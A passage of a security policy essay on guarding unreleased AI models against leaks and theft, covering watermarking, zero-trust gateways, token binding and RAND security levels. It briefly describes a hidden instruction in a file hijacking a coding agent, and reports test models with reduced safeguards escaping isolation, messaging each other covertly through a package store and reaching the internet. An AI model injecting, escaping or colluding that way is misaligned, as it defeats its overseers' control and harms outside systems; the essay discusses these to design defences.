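Public evidence that marking copies works is thin. Mensch said that Mistral's leaked copy carried a watermark and came from a customer's employee, but he didn't say whether Mistral used the watermark to trace it. The watermark didn't stop the employee, who may not have known it was there. Microsoft found Kibkalo because a blogger put a question to someone who then alerted the company. Take-Two would have had less need for Discord's records if a mark in the Grand Theft Auto VI build that leaked in August 2026 had led straight to the leaker. Rockstar may not have marked that build, or the mark may have led to somebody whose copy had been stolen.

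Companies may have caught many leakers through hidden marks without the public hearing about it. A company that catches someone this way has a good reason not to explain how, because the next leaker would look for the mark.

### Small circles and expiring builds

Limiting an unreleased product to a small group reduces the number of people who can leak it and leaves fewer suspects if it leaks anyway. This only works if the product stays inside the group. Kurtaj presumably didn't have permission to see Grand Theft Auto VI, but he got into the chat system that Rockstar's staff used. If a studio controls access to its builds but lets staff post clips in a large Slack channel, more people can see the game than the studio realizes.

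Some companies also set test versions to stop working on a certain date, or require a server's approval each time they start. These limits help with copies that testers forget to delete. They are less effective against a determined leaker, who may be able to remove the check, and they do nothing about footage already recorded. None of the six cases shows how much expiry dates help.

### What a company can take back

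An AI company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own machines, whereas a game studio can't take back a build it has handed out. OpenAI cut off access to Sora in three hours. Mistral couldn't do the same with Miqu because an employee of one of its customers had a copy of the model file.

Most staff use of an unreleased model resembles the Sora case, except when a researcher has the weights or a company gives them to a customer to run. Mistral's experience is a good reason to give far fewer people the ability to copy a model than to query it.

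Game studios can imitate this to some extent by running an unfinished game on their own servers and streaming the picture to testers. A tester could still film the screen, just as some people who tried Sora during those three hours posted their videos on social media.

### Who pays, and who finds out

A game leak mostly harms the studio and its staff. The studio has to investigate, it loses some of the surprise planned for customers, and competitors may learn its plans. Much of this damage ends when the game is released. For example, few people need the Grand Theft Auto VI clips that leaked in 2022 now that the finished game is on sale.

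A leaked model could harm people outside the company. If criminals obtained a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, the victims would include whoever ran the software they attacked. A company will therefore spend too little on security if it weighs the cost only against its own likely losses, as a game studio would. The danger may also continue after the model is released.

The Sora and Miqu leaks don't seem to have led to any documented attacks. Sora made ten-second videos, and Miqu was a good chatbot for early 2024. The case for worrying about dangerous abilities is based instead on what later models have done in tests.

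The comparison with games also makes theft from an AI company seem easier to detect than it is. In all six cases somebody drew attention to the leak. Kurtaj posted the clips, Rhysida demanded money, the blogger asked about the code, Prosser made videos, the artists wrote a manifesto and somebody put Miqu on 4chan. A spy with a stolen login doesn't want an audience, as people who leak games often do, so an AI company can't rely on finding out about the theft online.

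### Tracing a leaked answer

A model's answers are harder to mark than a game build. A build is a fixed file, so the studio can prepare each employee's copy in advance. A model writes each answer when someone asks for it and usually chooses its words partly at random, so two employees who ask the same question get different text even without marking. Statistical watermarks are of little use on text as short as a two-sentence screenshot.

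However, the same randomness makes a log very useful. Suppose that an answer contains 40 places where the model was equally likely to choose either of two words. There are then 2⁴⁰ possible versions, or about a trillion. The model will almost never write the same one twice, so if a screenshot of it appears online, the company can search its logs for the wording and find the account that received it. It doesn't need to have planted anything. (Some programs switch the randomness off, in which case two people who ask the same question may get the same answer.)

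The search fails if the company has no log of the text, or if the leaker describes the answer instead of copying it.

Planted details can still help trace leaks about a model, though not leaks of its answers. A company could give different teams different code names for the same model and see which one appears in the press. This causes little trouble when the detail is unimportant. If the company varied a test score or a launch date, colleagues would soon notice that their figures disagreed, and some might make decisions based on the wrong one. Employees who discovered the trick might also trust other internal documents less.

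### Why not just keep the circle small?

A small group of testers finds fewer faults before release than a large one. OpenAI said that hundreds of artists had helped it decide which features and safeguards Sora needed, and Anthropic improved Claude Mythos Preview after severe incidents with earlier internal versions.

The benefit is largest for rare faults. Imagine that a company tests a model for six weeks and each tester uses it for 40 hours a week. One fault appears on average once in 10,000 hours of use and another once in a million. The last column uses the earlier assumption that each user has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing a login or lending it to someone, scaled down to six weeks:

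| Testers | Chance of seeing the commoner fault | Chance of seeing the rarer fault | Chance of at least one lost or lent login |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 99% | 5% | 2% |
| 2,000 | Almost 100% | 38% | 21% |

Going from 20 testers to 200 seems worthwhile here, because nearly everyone would want to know about the more common fault before release, and the risk of a lost login is still low. Going to 2,000 is harder to judge. It hardly changes the chance of finding the more common fault, but it makes the company about eight times as likely to see the rarer one, which might delete a customer's files. It also makes a lost login about nine times as likely.

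The right number of testers depends on how much harm the model could do if misused. A one-in-five chance of a lost login may be acceptable for a model that makes short videos, but it is much too high for one that can break into operating systems. These numbers are invented, and real testers don't behave independently. Twenty people who all write the same kind of code will miss faults that one lawyer or accountant would find in a morning, so a company can also learn more from a small group by choosing people who do different kinds of work.

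A larger group doesn't need full access either. The company could let 2,000 employees use a version that refuses to help with hacking, and give the unfiltered version only to the 20 who test the model's hacking ability. It would still learn how the model handles ordinary office work, and most stolen logins would be much less useful to an attacker.

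## Checking the person, the device and the program on every request

A company that limits an unreleased model to a small group still has to check that each request comes from someone in that group. xAI's API accepted requests from anyone who held the right key, and an open model server accepts requests from anyone who can reach it. Zero trust is a stricter security design that checks every request individually and doesn't trust a request just because it comes from inside the company network. The best-documented example is BeyondCorp, which Google built for its own staff.

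### Why Google stopped trusting its network

In mid-December 2009, Google discovered that intruders had broken into its corporate systems and stolen intellectual property. According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), the attack came from China and also targeted at least twenty other large companies. One of the intruders' main aims was apparently to read the Gmail of Chinese human rights activists. Google thought the intruders had got into only two accounts, where they saw account details and subject lines but not the text of any emails.

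Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, said in a speech that security at the time was often "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle". Google had strong outer defenses, but an intruder who got past them had wide access inside. Walker said the attack convinced Google to redesign its network, which led to BeyondCorp.

The attack probably wasn't the only reason. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) doesn't mention it and describes other problems. By 2011, more employees were working away from the office and had to connect through a VPN, which makes a distant computer part of the company network. The VPN was awkward to use, especially on phones. Some contractors worked in the office but needed only a few of the company's systems, and people regularly brought infected laptops onto the network.

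Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, concluded that a company should assume its internal network is as dangerous as the public internet. Google therefore put its internal applications on the internet, behind a checkpoint, and began applying the same checks to employees in the office as to those in a coffee shop.

### How BeyondCorp decides

BeyondCorp starts with an inventory of Google's managed computers and phones. Each laptop has a certificate, a digital identity card that links it to its record in the inventory. A second database lists Google's staff and their groups. It is connected to the personnel system, so it is updated when somebody joins, changes roles or leaves.

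Requests go to an access proxy, a server between users and the company's applications. In Ward and Beyer's example, an engineer opens a code review tool and the laptop presents its certificate. The proxy has not yet identified the engineer, so it redirects the browser to single sign-on, where the engineer enters a password and a second proof of identity and receives a short-lived token. The proxy then checks that the person is in the engineering group, that the laptop is a managed device in good standing, and that both have a high enough trust level. It repeats these checks on every request and refuses the request if any of them fails.

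A second article called *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) explains how Google assigns a laptop its level of trust. A program combines data from more than 15 sources, including security scans and lists of installed software, and places each device in a tier. For a high tier, Google might require an encrypted disk, the latest security patches, working management software and records that agree with one another. A laptop that lacks a few minor patches drops to a middle tier and loses access to some applications. A laptop with a reported infection may be able to reach only the services that repair it, and Google can block a stolen one completely.

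Google gives its most trusted devices the shortest-lived credentials. Those devices can open the most sensitive systems, so Google checks more often that the right person is still using them. An AI company could do the same for devices that can access an unreleased model.

Central control also lets Google react quickly. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) describes a newly discovered flaw in plug-ins that came with its Chrome browser. Google wrote one rule that sent anyone with an outdated version to a page of update instructions, and was enforcing it company-wide within 30 minutes.

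### More than a decade of moving

Google started its BeyondCorp project in 2010, according to *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* (Saltonstall, 2017). *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google took years to make every device identify itself when it joined the network, and several more to connect the trust tiers. Once Google had an automatic process for moving devices, it moved over half of them within a year. But it was still moving the last groups of employees off the old VPN thirteen years after the project began, according to *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023).

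Google went slowly because it didn't want to stop people working. It installed software on laptops that recorded which connections the new rules would have blocked. If the rules would have allowed more than 99.99% of a laptop's traffic over 30 days, Google could start blocking the rest as a trial. A laptop that got through another 30 days was ready to move.

Keeping the device inventory accurate was one of the hardest parts. Staff mistyped serial numbers, and repairs moved parts between laptops, so a single record might describe two machines. Osborn and colleagues warn that errors in a tiny fraction of records could lock hundreds or thousands of employees out of their applications.

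Older software also caused problems. The proxy worked well with browser applications, but some engineering design programs relied on shared network drives and needed special solutions. Google granted exceptions to people who used such software, and full-time employees could grant themselves one by choosing from a list of known problems. Management lost interest after the first success, and the number of people with exceptions grew. Gonçalves and colleagues now recommend that every exception have an expiry date and a team responsible for it.

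An AI company could easily repeat this mistake. For example, a researcher with an urgent experiment might get permission to bypass the gateway for a week and still have it a year later.

In other ways, an AI company's task is easier. It can start with the service that runs its unreleased models and leave other software, such as payroll, for later. Requests to a model usually travel over HTTPS, the ordinary encrypted web protocol, which was the easy case for Google. The company can also buy many of the parts. NIST, the US standards agency, worked with 24 partners to build 19 example systems from commercially available products.

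The evidence that BeyondCorp prevents break-ins is weaker than its fame suggests. Osborn and colleagues believe it substantially improved Google's security, but the figures in Google's articles measure speed, adoption and support requests. Google also sells products based on the design. The case for it rests mostly on the reasoning that an intruder with one stolen laptop should get less if they have to pass a check at every application than if they have to pass only one.

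### NIST's seven principles

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* turns the approach into seven principles for any organisation. NIST presents them as ideals that few will meet in full. Each has a fairly direct use for an unreleased model:

| Principle | What it means for an unreleased model |
|---|---|
| Treat every data source and computing service as something to protect | The logs need protection, and so does a snapshot running on a researcher's spare machine |
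| Secure all communication, wherever it comes from | A request from the office gets the same checks as one from a coffee shop |
| Grant access to each resource separately, for one session, with only the powers the task needs | Permission to use one model doesn't open the next |
| Decide from current circumstances as well as fixed rules | An approved engineer on an infected laptop gets no answer |
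| Monitor the condition of every device | The company knows which laptops lack a security patch |
| Check identity and permission before granting access, and keep checking | A session can end halfway through if something changes |
| Collect information and use it to improve security | Refused requests show the company where somebody is probing |

NIST divides the checkpoint into a part that decides and a part that enforces the decision. In a large company this lets many gateways share one set of rules, so nobody has to update each gateway separately when an employee leaves.

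### One request for Osprey

Suppose Maya, the engineer in the earlier example, wants to ask an unreleased model called Osprey why a program crashes. Her company built its inference gateway from the parts described above.

Several of the checks use digital signatures, which prove that someone holds a secret number without revealing it. In an example with tiny numbers, Maya's hardware key holds the secret number 7, and the login service has the matching public numbers, 33 and 3. The service sends a random challenge, say 2. The key computes 2⁷, which is 128, divides it by 33 and returns the remainder, 29. The service then computes 29³, which is 24,389, and divides it by 33. The remainder is 2, the original challenge, which shows that the key holds the right secret. A thief who recorded the 29 couldn't use it to log in later, because the next challenge will be different. Real keys use enormous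 numbers, and often a different formula, so that nobody can work out the secret from the public part.

**The person.** Maya logs in and touches her hardware key, which follows the FIDO2 standard. Her browser includes the login page's address in the data the key signs. If the page is fake, the signed address is wrong and the real service rejects the signature. A password or six-digit code lacks this protection because Maya can type it into a fake page and the thief can pass it on to the real service.

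**The laptop.** Maya's laptop also signs a challenge while setting up its encrypted connection to the gateway. A security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) holds the laptop's secret, does the signing, and is designed never to release the secret. The certificate confirms that the matching public key belongs to this laptop. A thief who copies the certificate can't use it without the chip. Cittadini and colleagues note that a device's identity can be cloned unless secure hardware holds the secret. BeyondCorp also allowed software to hold some secrets, which seems too weak for a model like Claude Mythos Preview.

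The gateway looks up Maya's laptop in the inventory and finds that its disk is encrypted, its patches are up to date and its security software is running. If she had ignored an important update for two weeks, she would get a message telling her to install it.

Next, the gateway looks for an entitlement that names Osprey and Maya. Google's proxy usually tells services apart by web address, and Cittadini and colleagues say it would need changes to tell them apart by something inside the request. Many model servers use an API format that puts the model's name inside the request, so a gateway that reads only the address could let Maya through to every model on the server. The gateway has to read the name as well. It should also treat a helpful-only version of Osprey as a separate model with its own, much shorter list of users.

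Once all the checks pass, Maya's laptop receives a token that lasts one hour and works only for Osprey, at this gateway and from this laptop. The laptop can renew it automatically while she is logged in and still passes the checks. The gateway repeats the checks on every request, so if her project ends at three o'clock, her first request after that fails, even if her token has 40 minutes left.

One of two common ways to tie the token to the laptop uses mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides present certificates. The token contains a fingerprint of the laptop's certificate, and the gateway accepts the token only over a connection made with that certificate.

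*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes the other method. The token contains a fingerprint of the laptop's public key, and the laptop adds a short signed note to every request, giving the time, the address the request is going to and a number that the laptop will never use again. The method also lets a server detect replays, where a thief resends something copied from an earlier request. If the gateway receives the same number twice, it refuses the second request.

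Mutual TLS doesn't need a separate proof in each request, but it becomes awkward if other equipment decrypts the connection before it reaches the gateway. DPoP avoids this problem because it sends the proof inside the request. Google also found that certificates produced pop-up messages that annoyed employees, and that renewing a certificate required a browser restart.

### Programs that run with nobody present

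Much of the traffic to an unreleased model comes from programs. A training job may send the model millions of prompts, an evaluation script may run a test overnight, and a coding agent may keep running after its user has gone home. The usual shortcut is to give the program a long-lived API key, like the ones that leaked from xAI.

It is safer for a program to get its identity from the system that starts it. When Maya starts an evaluation of Osprey on the company's cluster, the scheduling software has a record of which job it started, on which machine, from which code and for whom. It gives the job a certificate in the name of "evaluation 5512, started by Maya" and a secret that stays on that machine. The job uses these to get a one-hour token for Osprey and replaces it every hour until the test ends, so the test can run overnight without anyone pasting a key into a file. SPIFFE, an open standard,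 defines a common format for such identities so that different systems can recognise them.

A program's permission can be much narrower than a person's, because the company knows what the program is supposed to do. If the evaluation has 5,000 questions and the answers average 2,000 tokens, it needs about 10 million tokens. The gateway could stop it at 12 million and end its permission when the job finishes. Someone who took over the job near the end would get about 2 million tokens, but someone who did so at the start could get all 12 million, enough for the 1,000 long examples that made such a difference in *s1*. So for a sensitive model, the gateway might also check that the questions come from the test.

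A coding agent needs its own identity and a link to the person it works for. Suppose Maya can use Osprey, read 30 code repositories and open the team's mailbox, and she tells an agent to fix a crash in one repository. The agent should get only the access that Maya has and the task requires, which here means Osprey and that one repository. The log then records that the agent acted for Maya, so an investigator can tell which of them sent a strange request. When Maya loses access to Osprey, her agents lose it too.

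NIST treats the identity of software agents as an open problem. It warns that agents may face weaker authentication than people do, for example an API key instead of a second login factor. An attacker may also be able to trick an agent into using its permissions on the attacker's behalf. For example, a hidden instruction in a file could make Maya's agent send prompts to Osprey and post the answers somewhere public. The requests would pass every identity check because they would come from Maya's agent. Narrow permissions limit the damage, and limiting where the agent can send data could stop the answers from getting out.

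Such decisions are too frequent for people to make by hand. A LinkedIn post about Google's newer security system, quoted in InfoQ (2026), describes thousands of workers growing to hundreds of thousands and then being joined by "millions of agents".

### No way around the gateway

These checks don't help if someone can send a prompt straight to the model server. NIST compares the problem to an airport, where passengers are all trusted equally in the boarding area once they have gone through security. The checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, so NIST advises making the trusted area as small as possible. For an unreleased model, the trusted area lies between the gateway and the server. If that area is an ordinary part of the company network, an infected laptop can reach the server without going through any of the checks.

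Google addresses this by having the proxy and the applications behind it prove their identities to each other. An Osprey server built this way accepts a connection only if it comes with the gateway's certificate, so it rejects a direct connection from Maya's laptop even though she has permission to use Osprey. The gateway also removes the user's credential from each request before passing it on, so an intruder who takes over the server can't collect users' credentials.

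The hardest servers to control are those that researchers start by hand. A company could keep the weights encrypted and supply the decryption key only to servers that its own platform has started with the gateway check switched on. Researchers will accept this more readily if setup is quick, and would find ways around the gateway if it took a week. Google let the owners of each application write their own proxy settings, and Cittadini and colleagues report that the time needed to set up a new application fell to minutes.

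Some training jobs exchange so much data with the model that a gateway would slow them down. Google had a similar problem with remote desktop software, which lets someone control a distant computer and feels sluggish with even a small delay. It solved this by checking permission at the proxy when a session starts and then letting the two computers connect directly. A training job could similarly get a short-lived permit from the gateway and present it to the model server. The company would lose some detail in its logs, but the server would still refuse anyone without a permit.

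If the gateway breaks, nobody can use the model, including the people who need to repair the gateway. Google's engineers built emergency routes that don't depend on the proxy, and let only a very small group restore the inventory. Emergency routes bypass the gateway, so a company should raise an alarm whenever anyone uses one.

### One hour instead of 59 days

xAI's first leaked key still worked 59 days after GitGuardian's scanner found it. That is 59 × 24 = 1,416 hours, so the key lasted 1,416 times as long as a one-hour token would have. A thief who wanted the same amount of access with one-hour tokens would have had to steal 1,416 of them, one after another. The next table uses the rate of 100 tokens a second from earlier sections and the 10,000-token examples from the section on distillation:

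| What the thief copies | Time it works elsewhere | Tokens | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key valid for 59 days | 1,416 hours | 510 million | About 51,000 |
| A one-hour token | 1 hour at most | 360,000 | 36 |
| A one-hour token tied to a laptop | None | 0 | 0 |

A thief will usually get less than the full hour, and half an hour on average if the theft is equally likely at any moment in the token's life. The one-hour limit also interrupts long tasks. Anthropic's engineers left Mythos Preview to look for flaws overnight, but an agent using a stolen token would fail at its first request after the token expired.

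A thief could still do some harm in an hour, such as by asking the model a few well-chosen questions about how the company trained it or having it examine a single program for flaws. The thief could also multiply the token count by sending many requests at once, unless the gateway limits them.

Tying the token to the laptop protects the company during that hour. Suppose a thief copies Maya's token at 2:10, when it has 50 minutes left, and sends it from another computer. The gateway requires a signature from the chip in Maya's laptop, which the thief can't produce, so it rejects the request. The company also learns that something is wrong, because a valid token without its matching signature almost always means a theft or a badly configured program. Either is worth investigating at once. If the token weren't tied to the laptop, the thief's requests would look exactly like Maya's until somebody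 noticed what the thief was asking.

### What still gets through

Malware on Maya's laptop can get past most of these checks. It can wait until she has logged in and then send its own prompts, because the security chip signs for any program on the laptop that has permission to use it. Tying the token to the laptop still helps a little, because the attacker has to keep working through that machine, where security software may notice, and loses access when the company takes it off the network. For the most dangerous models, the gateway could require a fresh touch of the hardware key every few minutes. Malware then couldn't send prompts while Maya is asleep, but it could still send them shortly after she touches the key. Separate computers that run only the approved chat program would give better protection, but Maya would need a second machine on her desk.

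A flaw in the login service, like the one at OpenAI, is worse, because the gateway relies on that service to identify people. A device check would still keep out an intruder who doesn't have the right laptop, but only if it is separate from the login service. If one administrator's account controls both the login service and the device inventory, an intruder who takes over that account can register a laptop and give it permission to use every model. NIST warns about this risk and advises companies to log and audit every change to the system that makes access decisions. Requiring a second person to approve any new permission to use an unreleased model would also make sense.

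The list of entitlements also needs protection because, as NIST points out, an attacker who reads the access rules learns which accounts are most worth stealing. If only 20 people can use the helpful-only version of Osprey, an attacker who reads the list knows to target those 20.

If Maya herself decides to copy Osprey's answers, she will pass every check, because she is an authorised user with a valid key, laptop and entitlement. The gateway can still limit her to the models she needs, keep a reliable record of her requests under her name and supply data for the kind of metering described earlier. NIST expects a system that monitors behaviour to notice unusual patterns sooner than a traditional network would, though slow copying of a small number of answers would still be hard to spot.

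### What AI companies say they have built

The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* lists six measures that OpenAI proposed in May 2024, mainly to protect model weights. The weights are exposed because a model has to be online for people to use it. The measures included trusted computing for AI chips, which uses security features built into the chips, and keeping networks and customers separate from one another.

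A month later, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) outlined how the company secures the supercomputers on which it trains its models. McKay, in *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, called it a rare glimpse. Both accounts are more than two years old and predate OpenAI's heavy use of coding agents, which has required the company to give identities to many more programs.

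OpenAI's Control Room, announced in November 2026, is closer to the design in this section because the model server itself checks each job's permission. This gives OpenAI one of the harder parts of a gateway for programs, though it built the system to stop misbehaving models. The published description covers jobs, and it's unclear from it whether an employee's chat request has to come from a registered laptop. The agent controls Anthropic has described are meant to guard against employees' accidents, not stolen logins.

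In July 2026, Google announced an extension of the zero-trust approach called Beyond Zero. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes how the system decides whether to allow each action by a person or an agent, instead of controlling access only by application. A typical rule under BeyondCorp might let an engineer open the bug tracker, while a Beyond Zero rule can let an agent read one entry in the tracker but not delete it. If an action looks risky, the system can require further proof or cut off access while it investigates.

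This would suit an unreleased model well. A company could let Maya ask Osprey questions but require a second check before she exports a thousand saved answers or turns off a safety filter. Adkins and Ramamoorthy report that early versions inside Google have improved detection of misused access and protection of intellectual property. They give no figures and don't say whether employees' requests to unreleased Gemini models go through the system.

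## Should internal serving match the public API?

A company that checks every person, laptop and program still has to decide how strict the rules should be for its own staff. The simplest policy would be to give the internal service the same protections as the public API. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any company does this, because AI companies publish much more about how they protect their public services than about how they protect internal ones.

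OpenAI has recently said more than most. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The internal column in this table contains only what companies have stated publicly:

| Control | Public API | Internal service |
|---|---|---|
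| Login | A key that works for whoever holds it | OpenAI lists multi-factor login for access to weights. Unknown for staff who only ask questions |
| Entitlement | Customers can use the models their account covers | OpenAI gave staff "limited" use of one model, and Anthropic reports "widespread" use of another. Unknown who decides, or when access ends |
| Usage limits | Providers cap and bill each account | OpenAI measures what its researchers spend. Unknown whether it caps them |
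| Misuse filters | Filters block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | OpenAI uses the same filters for everyday staff use, but weaker safeguards in some tests. Anthropic keeps helpful-only versions. Unknown who can use them |
| Raw probabilities | OpenAI and Google restricted these after researchers recovered part of a model | Unknown |
| Logging and review | OpenAI searches across accounts for misuse and distillation | OpenAI monitors all frontier-model output, and Anthropic reviews most use of its frontier agents afterwards. Unknown how long either keeps the logs |
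| Separation of systems | A customer's request normally can't reach the company's code or Slack | OpenAI's staff models can reach its code, its Slack and the internet. Unknown whether staff and customers share servers |
| Speed of revocation | OpenAI disables keys leaked on GitHub within seconds | OpenAI can stop a research job within 35 seconds. Unknown for a staff chat |
| Outside testing | Outside groups test OpenAI's most capable models before release | Four groups assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring. Unknown whether anyone tests how far a thief could get with a staff login |

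Monitoring is the one area where the internal service may be ahead. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's system examined tens of millions of sessions in which staff used coding agents over five months. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate tests, and none triggered an alert of the highest severity. The system also caught every case that employees reported separately. This is encouraging evidence that it can detect misbehaving models, which employees may notice and report, but much weaker evidence that it can detect theft, because thieves won't report themselves and so provide no cases to check the system against.

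OpenAI also cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations, which audit whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. These evaluations support OpenAI's security programme as a whole, but the published description doesn't supply any of the information missing from the table.

### Matching the public API

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, supports one version of matching in *Securing AI Model Weights*. It advises companies with sufficiently capable models not to run a separate API that escapes the usual limits or monitoring. OpenAI partly follows this by applying its public filters to everyday staff use. Matching also helps with security because attackers probe public services every day, which tends to expose weaknesses, and one fix can then protect both customers and staff.

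But outsiders have copied models through public APIs on a large scale. The campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba began two months after Anthropic described its defences against distillation. A company that gave its staff the same service would leave its unreleased models open to the same kind of copying.

I think these defences work better against mass copying by employees, who normally have only one account each, and this supports matching the public API. But having only one account doesn't do much to stop someone who wants a few thousand examples or a single dangerous answer.

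xAI's leaked keys come close to a direct test, because xAI seems to have served its private models through its public API. A public API has to admit paying strangers on their own computers, so it can't insist on a company laptop. It also protects something already on sale, which is usually less worth stealing than access to an unreleased model.

Matching the public API would be a big improvement on an improvised server with no login, but it isn't enough for a model that the company has decided not to release.

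### Looser rules for vetted staff

OpenAI argues for fewer safeguards in some research, though not for looser staff access in general. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that research settings differ from customers' because models in development may not have finished their safety training. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company reduced safeguards in its internal hacking tests to measure the risks fully. If a model refuses to attack a computer, testers can't measure how well it could do so, and the company needs to know this before it can design filters for the public version.

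The other argument for looser rules is that a company knows its employees. It interviews them, checks their references and can dismiss them, none of which is true of a customer who signs up with a credit card.

The best argument against looser rules is one of those hacking tests. In July 2026, models running with reduced safeguards got past OpenAI's isolation and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly involved was an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. It wrote files to an internal store of software packages, and agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the store to exchange messages. The model also reached the internet through the store.

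The reply is that a hacking test needs a model with fewer filters, but not a weaker barrier around it. OpenAI seems to have drawn roughly this conclusion. It strengthened the barriers, but the models it used to test them found several ways through. OpenAI lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks. So the barriers need as much testing as the models.

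The vetting argument is the weaker of the two. RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks for a company with only good ordinary security. Vetting Maya, the engineer in the earlier examples, also doesn't stop a thief who is using her account.

### Stricter rules for stronger models

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, makes the fullest case for protecting internal models better than public ones. It proposes "differential security", under which any internal model that poses more risk than the company's best public model gets stronger protection by default. Some internal models are simply ahead of the public ones, but the essay also lists versions that are dangerous by design:

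- helpful-only models
- "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour
- more permissive versions for trusted experts in fields such as cybersecurity
- models that researchers have trained on dangerous material to find out how much harm they could do

Acharya and Delaney write in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that internal models may be well ahead of public ones for months in areas such as hacking and biotechnology, which makes them a prime target for foreign governments. They think current security is probably insufficient against such attackers.

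OpenAI already accepts part of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rule that a model with "Critical" capabilities needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The rule now applies to Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 as the first model to reach that level in hacking. However, the essay points out that the rule misses models just below the threshold, and models that nobody evaluates because the company doesn't intend to release them.

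METR found that 11 of the 12 published company policies commit to securing model weights, but none of the nine common elements it identified deals specifically with who may query an unreleased model.

The main objection to stricter rules is that they slow research. A company that makes its engineers wait may fall behind a competitor, and frustrated engineers may set up their own servers. Among the experts RAND consulted, the most controversial measures were those that most threatened productivity, collaboration and culture.

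*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies keep an inventory of internal models, sort them automatically by risk and apply extra protection only where it is needed. It also suggests surveying staff about how they want to work before designing the controls.

This seems to me the best of the three policies because it keeps the sound part of the argument for looser rules. Researchers still get an unfiltered model, but on a better protected service. The weak point is the sorting, because if a team makes a small, dangerous variant and nobody adds it to the inventory, it will get only whatever protection the team happens to give it.

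### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* gives companies a way to describe how strict they want to be. RAND interviewed security specialists from government, industry and AI companies, then defined five levels by the attackers a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | An example of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Single sign-on and multi-factor login | Not specified |
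| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Hardware security keys for sensitive work | Not specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy | 2 |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights | 8 |

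Level three matters most for staff access because it is the first level to treat insiders as potential attackers. At this level, RAND advises that even people with permission to work on the model should not be able to read the weights directly. Staff could use a service that accepts text and returns only text or token scores. Researchers who need to run their own code on the weights could do so on a machine that limits outgoing data to a very low rate, such as 400 kilobytes an hour. Work that needs the most flexibility could take place on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may bring storage devices in or take them out.

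RAND would let at most 100 people use the machine with limited output, 50 use the isolated network and 20 copy the weights. It sets no limit on how many people may query the model, because it assumes that the public can do so. The report covers theft of the weights and explicitly excludes misuse of legitimate APIs, so its limits aren't advice on how many employees should be able to chat with an unreleased model.

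RAND suggests that a researcher could take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, taking out a one-terabyte model would take 1,000 months, or about 83 years. (RAND warns that a thief might need only a tenth of the data or less, which would cut the time to about eight years or less.) But one month's gigabyte could hold about 25,000 training examples of 10,000 tokens each.

Limits on speed have the same problem. RAND says that at 100 tokens a second, stealing the weights through a single login would probably take months. But at that rate a thief could collect 864 long examples a day, nearly as many as the *s1* experiment needed.

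RAND's third level calls for monitoring that looks for distillation, blocks it, and suspends the account in severe cases. It should add up each person's queries across many small sessions, and also check everyone's queries together in case an attacker is using several accounts.

The experts agreed on most of levels one and two but much less on the rest. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They were just as divided on limiting output speed. Some thought level three was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore best read as a rough scale, and RAND says they aren't a complete standard.

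### What level five would mean for Maya

In 2024 RAND judged security level 5 impossible to achieve with existing technology. Later work has focused on making it possible. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the American think tank IFP, called for a national effort to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to adopt it within six months of deciding to.

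*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft of the requirements, which are meant to protect against attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though the draft says this doesn't mean they endorse all of it.

The draft goes further than RAND did by including internal deployment in the isolated network and by treating a model's outputs as assets to protect, because a thief could use them for distillation. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research, where the internal service would be the main business because models earn more by doing that research than by serving customers.

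Suppose Maya wants to ask Osprey, her company's unreleased model, why a program crashes, and Osprey has level-five protection. Osprey's network has no outside connection, so she can't use her ordinary laptop. She has to go to a windowless, shielded room with two interlocking doors, and leave her phone outside because wireless devices aren't allowed. Staff have one of five sensitivity levels, and unless Maya has the highest, somebody who does must stay with her throughout. If her program came from outside the network, the company first holds it in a separate area and screens it for hidden attacks on the model.

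Hardly anyone could use a model this way for everyday work. A company might accept that restriction for one extremely dangerous model, or for AI agents that do most of their research without people present. The draft lets agents run experiments on the isolated network, outside the much smaller areas that hold the weights. It doesn't yet include defences designed specifically against a misaligned model, but the group expects to address this later.

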